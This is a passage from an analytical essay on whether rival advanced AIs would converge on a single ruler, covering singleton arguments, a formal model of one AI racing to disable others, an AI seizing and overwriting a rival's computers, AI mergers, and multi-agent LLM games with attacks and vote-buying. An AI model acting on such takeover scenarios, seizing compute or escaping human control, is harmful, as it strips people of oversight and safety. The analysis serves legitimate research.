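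The comparison also depends on where one draws the borders. The model's "China" is the land south of the Great Wall, roughly the area that Chinese empires came to govern. Its "Europe" ends at a line from St. Petersburg to Trieste, chosen because people west of it had similar marriage customs. A region defined partly by the reach of a past empire is more likely to look easy to unite.

Outside Eurasia, the standard version does much worse. It produces several large states in sub-Saharan Africa, where before 1500 few lasted long, and puts the great empires of the Americas in Argentina and the eastern United States. The researchers brought the results closer to history by delaying state formation in Africa and allowing for tropical disease. For the Americas, they added the slow spread of maize and the use of seabird droppings as fertilizer in Peru. Each correction has historical support, but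 the researchers made them after seeing the model's errors, so the improved maps are not an independent test of the model.

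## Rival AI agents

The states in those simulations could not copy one another's reforms. AI systems are software, so they can copy much more, including themselves and some of a rival's skills. Copying could change every part of subordination cost. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether one system would end up above all the others.

### The singleton and its alternative

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a dictator, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even many agents who have come to share the same values. A singleton therefore does not require one rival to rule the others, and Song's claim could be true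 even in a world with a singleton.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He points to the long growth of political organization from hunter-gatherer bands to nation-states and international bodies, although the number of independent countries has more than doubled since 1946. He also argues that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up, and that better surveillance might then keep it in power permanently.

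Others expect many AIs of comparable ability to coexist, partly because a small head start may not grow into a decisive lead. Suppose two AIs each double their capability every six months by improving their own design, and one is three months ahead. The leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If doubling took only a week, the same three months would make the leader about 8,000 times as capable. A decisive lead therefore requires the doubling time to be much shorter than the head start. The time needed to build chips and power plants may keep doubling slow, and if improvements become harder to find, the rival will catch up.

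If capabilities add up as resources do in Niou and Ordeshook's model, a leader that is 1.4 times as capable as each of two rivals is weaker than the two together. But the rivals have to recognize the danger and combine soon enough, and fast growth leaves them less time.

### Lag, attack and defense

In a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between an AI that wants to disable its rivals and a later one that wants to protect itself. Each AI goes through a takeoff, after which it can act on its own and plan an attack or a defense. Let T be the length of takeoff, which is the same for both, and L the laggard's delay in starting. If preparing an attack takes A and preparing a defense takes D, the leader can attack at time T + A, and the laggard is safe from time L + T + D. The leader wins if

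A < L + D.

T cancels out, so a slow takeoff protects the laggard only if it changes one of the other three times. The leader also wins if attack and defense take the same amount of time, because the laggard starts later.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as random. In one example, the lag (L) averages 15 units of time, the attack (A) 30 and the defense (D) 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. L + D − A then averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if L + D − A is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above its average, so the probability of a single winner is about 0.003. That probability would be 0.32 if the attack averaged 20 units and 0.75 if it averaged 15.

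The low figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defense may take longer than attack, and that the lag alone may be longer than the attack. Either would be enough for the leader to win. They draw on research about cyberattacks, which suggests that small investments favor the attacker and larger ones may favor the defender. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1 percent chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found, but a defender that finds and fixes all 100 is safe.

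An AI may also decide that attacking isn't worth the risk. Suppose it values sole control at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 50, and it expects its rival to defend. If it knows it is ahead, it gains by attacking when the leader's attack has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If it thinks it is equally likely to be behind, and an attack from behind would certainly fail, that chance must exceed 40 percent. Uncertainty about who leads also gives it more reason to defend, since its rival may be ahead and about to attack.

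But defense is worthwhile only if it has a fair chance of being ready in time. If whoever is ahead would almost certainly win, an AI that may be behind gains little by defending, and both AIs may attack out of fear.

Having more rivals also favors defense in this model. A leader that wants sole control has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. Each AI also faces more possible attackers, which makes defense more valuable. If a leader had an 80 percent chance against each rival and the results were independent, it would have a 51 percent chance of defeating all of three rivals and an 11 percent chance of defeating all of ten. But if all ten ran on the same software, one flaw might expose them all, and the leader's chance of defeating them all could stay at 80 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a more heterogeneous population of AIs would be harder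 for any one AI to disable. They add that such a population would offer more opportunities for trade, but might make it harder to align all the AIs with human interests using one method.

The model assumes that the AIs do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with Fearon's explanations for war, including the commitment problem, since the leader could still attack a laggard that had made concessions. They concede that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement. The model also leaves out the burden of ruling a defeated rival, because a successful attack permanently disables the loser.

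### Replacing a rival instead of ruling it

A human conqueror usually needs the work of the people it has conquered, so their resistance reduces what the conquest is worth. An AI, A, that seized the computers of a rival, B, could delete B and run copies of itself on them. Suppose the computers can produce output worth 50 a year. If A forced B to keep working, B might hold back half its effort and produce only 25, while supervising it might take 30, so A would lose 5 a year. If A's copies could do the work and supervising them took only 2, A would gain 48 a year.

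Being hard to rule would then no longer protect B. B would no longer exist, so the outcome would not be a hierarchy over it. A would still need control of the computers and their power supply, and the owners could resist or switch the computers off.

*The Many Kings Problem* raises a related difficulty for its own argument. Developers could merge the weights of two models (the numbers a model learns in training) or use distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Song thinks these methods could absorb a rival's way of thinking with a tiny fraction of the effort it once took to assimilate a people by force. A rival with rare skills is also less safe if others can copy those skills. In the earlier example, A had reason to leave the toolmaker free because forced labor would have made worse tools. If A could learn to make the tools by studying them, it would no longer need the toolmaker.

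An AI agent can copy a rival's skills by training on its outputs, a method called distillation, but this does not by itself give it authority over the rival. The rival still has its own weights, computers and customers. Distillation can also help a laggard catch up with a leader, which reduces heterogeneity in skill and perhaps in judgment.

### Organizations made of copies

Copying could also remove a limit on an organization's size. *AGIs as collectives* argues that even if developers train only one AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like a person's), they will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn.

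In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that such copies would avoid many of the conflicts that hold back large companies. An employee may hide information from a manager to get a raise or avoid work, but copies with the same values could ask one another for the truth. Without these conflicts, Dai expects that it could be most efficient for one AGI to control an entire economy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. Qin used bribes to break up the last major alliance against it, a tactic that might fail against an organization of copies.

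Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that large organizations have other problems too. Employees who fully support a company's plan may still find it too complicated to understand, and explaining it to everyone takes a lot of work. Shah also doubted that governments would let companies merge without limit, or that less efficient countries would disappear. Dai answered that countries which refused to centralize might survive but would fall behind and lose influence, and that military competition would add to the pressure to centralize.

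Dai's argument makes large AI organizations more plausible, but copies of an AI share aims only if they want the same outcome. Two copies that each want their own company to win have opposing goals despite their identical design. Copies are also likely to share weaknesses, so an argument or software flaw that defeats one may defeat them all.

### Merging

Two AIs might also combine by agreement, without either submitting to the other. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) suggested that they could build a third AI, give it a weighted average of their goals and transfer everything they own to it. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than checking what program an existing AI was running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

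A merger of this kind could solve the commitment problem, because neither party would keep separate forces it could use to break the agreement. AIs that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. Dai noted that they might need a trusted third party to check the changes, and that none would exist once only two groups were left.

Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) found cases in which the AIs would refuse to merge. Suppose one AI wants to turn at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60 percent into staples. A merged AI that gave both goals equal weight would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed. If it had a 95 percent chance of making enough paperclips and a 94 percent chance of making enough staples, it would always choose paperclips. The AI that wants staples would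 foresee this and refuse to merge.

A coin toss would give each goal nearly an even chance, but an AI that simply maximized the weighted average would have no reason to toss the coin, so the two AIs would have to build the toss into their agreement. The result could hold because neither side would have an army, unlike the loser of Powell's coin toss for a throne.

Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination uses a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own, which is more than the dollar is worth. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance and expect only 1.35 from trying it, so it would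 try neither. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

### Merging when beliefs differ

AIs can still agree if their successor does not average their beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

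A robot that kept the relative weight of their interests fixed could not carry out this bet. Critch and Russell prove that if an agreement cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other, it must change the weights as evidence comes in. Critch had stated the rule in an earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). The robot should judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. After a second prediction with the same probabilities and the same result, it would be 81 times Bob's.

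Differences in judgment can therefore make a merger more attractive, since each party expects to win the bet. But a party that made enough wrong predictions would have almost no influence left. It would have agreed in advance to something close to submission because it did not expect to lose.

The result has limits that matter for Song's argument. Alice and Bob must know each other's beliefs and the rule the robot will follow, and they still have to bargain over the starting weights. Evidence can shift those weights only if they made different predictions. If they disagree about who has the right to rule, there may be no observation that could settle the matter, in which case the weights will not change.

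### Can AIs trust a merger?

Language models are neural networks, and developers do not write a model's goals down as a formula, so two AIs could not merge by averaging their formulas. They might instead train a joint successor, but it could behave well in tests and later serve only one of them. Suppose each AI would gain 10 units of value from an honest merger and lose 60 if the successor secretly served its partner. Each should refuse if it thinks the chance of a successor that secretly serves its partner is above about 14 percent.

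An AI also cannot transfer computers that belong to a company or a government. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that does not. Dai worries that this would make AIs under human control less competitive. But as long as people can enforce their control, different owners could keep AIs apart even if the AIs would prefer to merge.

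### Song's three regimes

*The Many Kings Problem* describes three possible outcomes for a world of powerful AIs. In "hegemonic convergence", one authority settles disputes and its rivals no longer matter. In "escalatory fragmentation", nobody can settle disputes and the damage from conflict grows. The "coexistence corridor" lies between these, with several powers limiting their conflicts because all-out war would harm every one of them too much. Song argues that rivals cannot agree on who should decide, which is meant to explain why no power in the corridor becomes the final authority.

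According to Song, hegemony replaces the corridor if three things happen together. One faction becomes so strong that resisting it does its rivals more harm than good. It eliminates the alternative designs that lead AIs to judge differently. And so little competition remains that stubborn commitments are no longer useful. Song thinks this combination is hard to achieve by conquest, because a faction that tries to dominate the others makes them more committed to resisting. But a company could remove a rival design without a fight by buying a competitor or copying its models.

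Song concedes that a few companies with overlapping infrastructure now develop the most advanced AI, and that this situation does not favor coexistence. This is a large concession because the two conditions in Song's claim may not hold for the case Song most wants to explain.

It may also be too large a concession. Having a few companies is different from having one, since three rivals can be very stable in the coalition models. Companies that train nearly identical models still have different owners, who may each refuse to obey the others. Similar designs would weaken Song's explanation, which depends on differences in judgment, but rivals could remain independent for other reasons.

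### Would capable agents need a ruler?

In *Three Notions of “Power”*, John Wentworth argues that we overestimate how much advanced AIs will care about ruling one another. He distinguishes dominance, which makes others back down, from bargaining power and from the ability to get what one wants, and someone can have one of these without much of another. The Chinese emperor Zhu Di received shows of submission from foreign envoys but often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought, while the founders of Instagram had only 13 employees when they sold the company for $1 billion. Wentworth sees dominance as a simple habit that evolved to help animals avoid harmful fights, and he expects more capable agents to rely mostly on other means.

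Wentworth also thinks hierarchies work badly at large scale, because too many decisions have to wait for the person at the top. Markets let people coordinate through prices if they can divide the work into standard products whose quality buyers can check. An AI that could keep track of everything itself would not need subordinates.

One reader objected that defense, law and taxes all depend on dominance, and another that a society of AIs would need a monopoly on violence to keep order. A third argued that the ability to make credible threats is the important part of dominance, regardless of animals' instincts. Capable agents can make threats, as in the examples from Fearon and Schelling.

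Wentworth answered that small groups of people often rely on reputation, and that more capable agents might do so on a larger scale. Even if they needed an enforcer, Wentworth argued, it could protect property and contracts and leave everything else to the market. But an enforcer whose decisions bind everyone creates a hierarchy as defined here, even if that hierarchy has only one layer. Wentworth gives good reasons to doubt that capable agents would organize their daily work through long chains of command, but these reasons are much less relevant to whether one agent would control the use of force.

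### Teams of language models

A developer that builds a team of AI agents can appoint one of them as manager. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams with and without a manager that can send work back. In each of its 43 pairs of runs, the same language models fill the same roles, and a panel of five models scores the reports. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) uses 480 simulations to compare groups of eight agents with no leader, a fixed leader or an elected one. Such experiments can help a developer choose how to organize a team, but they provide little evidence about independent rivals, because the developer has already decided that the agents will accept the rules.

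*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added punishments, pay and elections. In each round, five agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to contribute to a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it gave. In some versions, a manager could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent. The agents could elect a new manager every five rounds.

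Without a manager or communication, agents running Grok 3 contributed something 16 percent of the time, and agents running Qwen Plus never did. With a manager that could punish them, Grok agents always contributed and Qwen agents did so 56 to 76 percent of the time. When the manager received a salary, agents from most model families privately offered deals to win or keep the position.

Groups whose agents all ran the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups did so 8.3 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence that differences among agents make leadership less secure, because even with an 8.3 percent chance of replacement each time, 27 elections would pass without a change about one time in ten. The agents also could not abolish the manager's position or leave the group.

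### Language models as rivals

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied agents that had opposing interests and no manager. In each period, every agent chose either to attack or to do nothing, and the game ended when any agent attacked. An agent did best by attacking alone, next best under peace, worse in a mutual attack, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. Four models played 20 games under each condition.

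| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Two agents that could send public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that knew there were ten periods | 100% |

Across all four conditions, the war rate was 96 percent for GPT-5 and 32.5 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the ordinary two-agent game, but 30 percent of its games with three agents ended in war.

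The agents in each game ran the same model but often attacked each other. This supports the doubt about organizations made of copies, since copies may fight if each has its own interests to protect. It also shows that agents can fail to form either a hierarchy or a peaceful balance.

The increase in war with three agents seems to conflict with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that more rivals favor defense. But Chupilkin's agents could not build defenses or form alliances. Each additional agent was another possible first attacker, and an agent could avoid the worst result only by attacking.

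Newer models have replaced those used in both experiments, so the exact rates may be out of date. The games also leave out most of what subordination involves. Chupilkin's attackers did not have to govern anyone afterwards, and the managers in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment got their position without having to defeat anyone.

Some agents may gain influence without being appointed. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports sessions of about an hour with 9 to 25 agents. The agents imitated some peers more than others, even before the experimenters introduced a ranking. But an agent that copies another can stop at any time, and the sessions were too short to show whether the same agents would keep leading.

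Alliances among language models have received less attention. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that most research has covered two-player games, and proposes a formal model in which agents with different capabilities choose which group to join. In the coalition models, weaker rivals stay independent largely because they can combine against the strongest. Experiments that let agents form such alliances would therefore be a much better test of whether one AI could come to rule the others.
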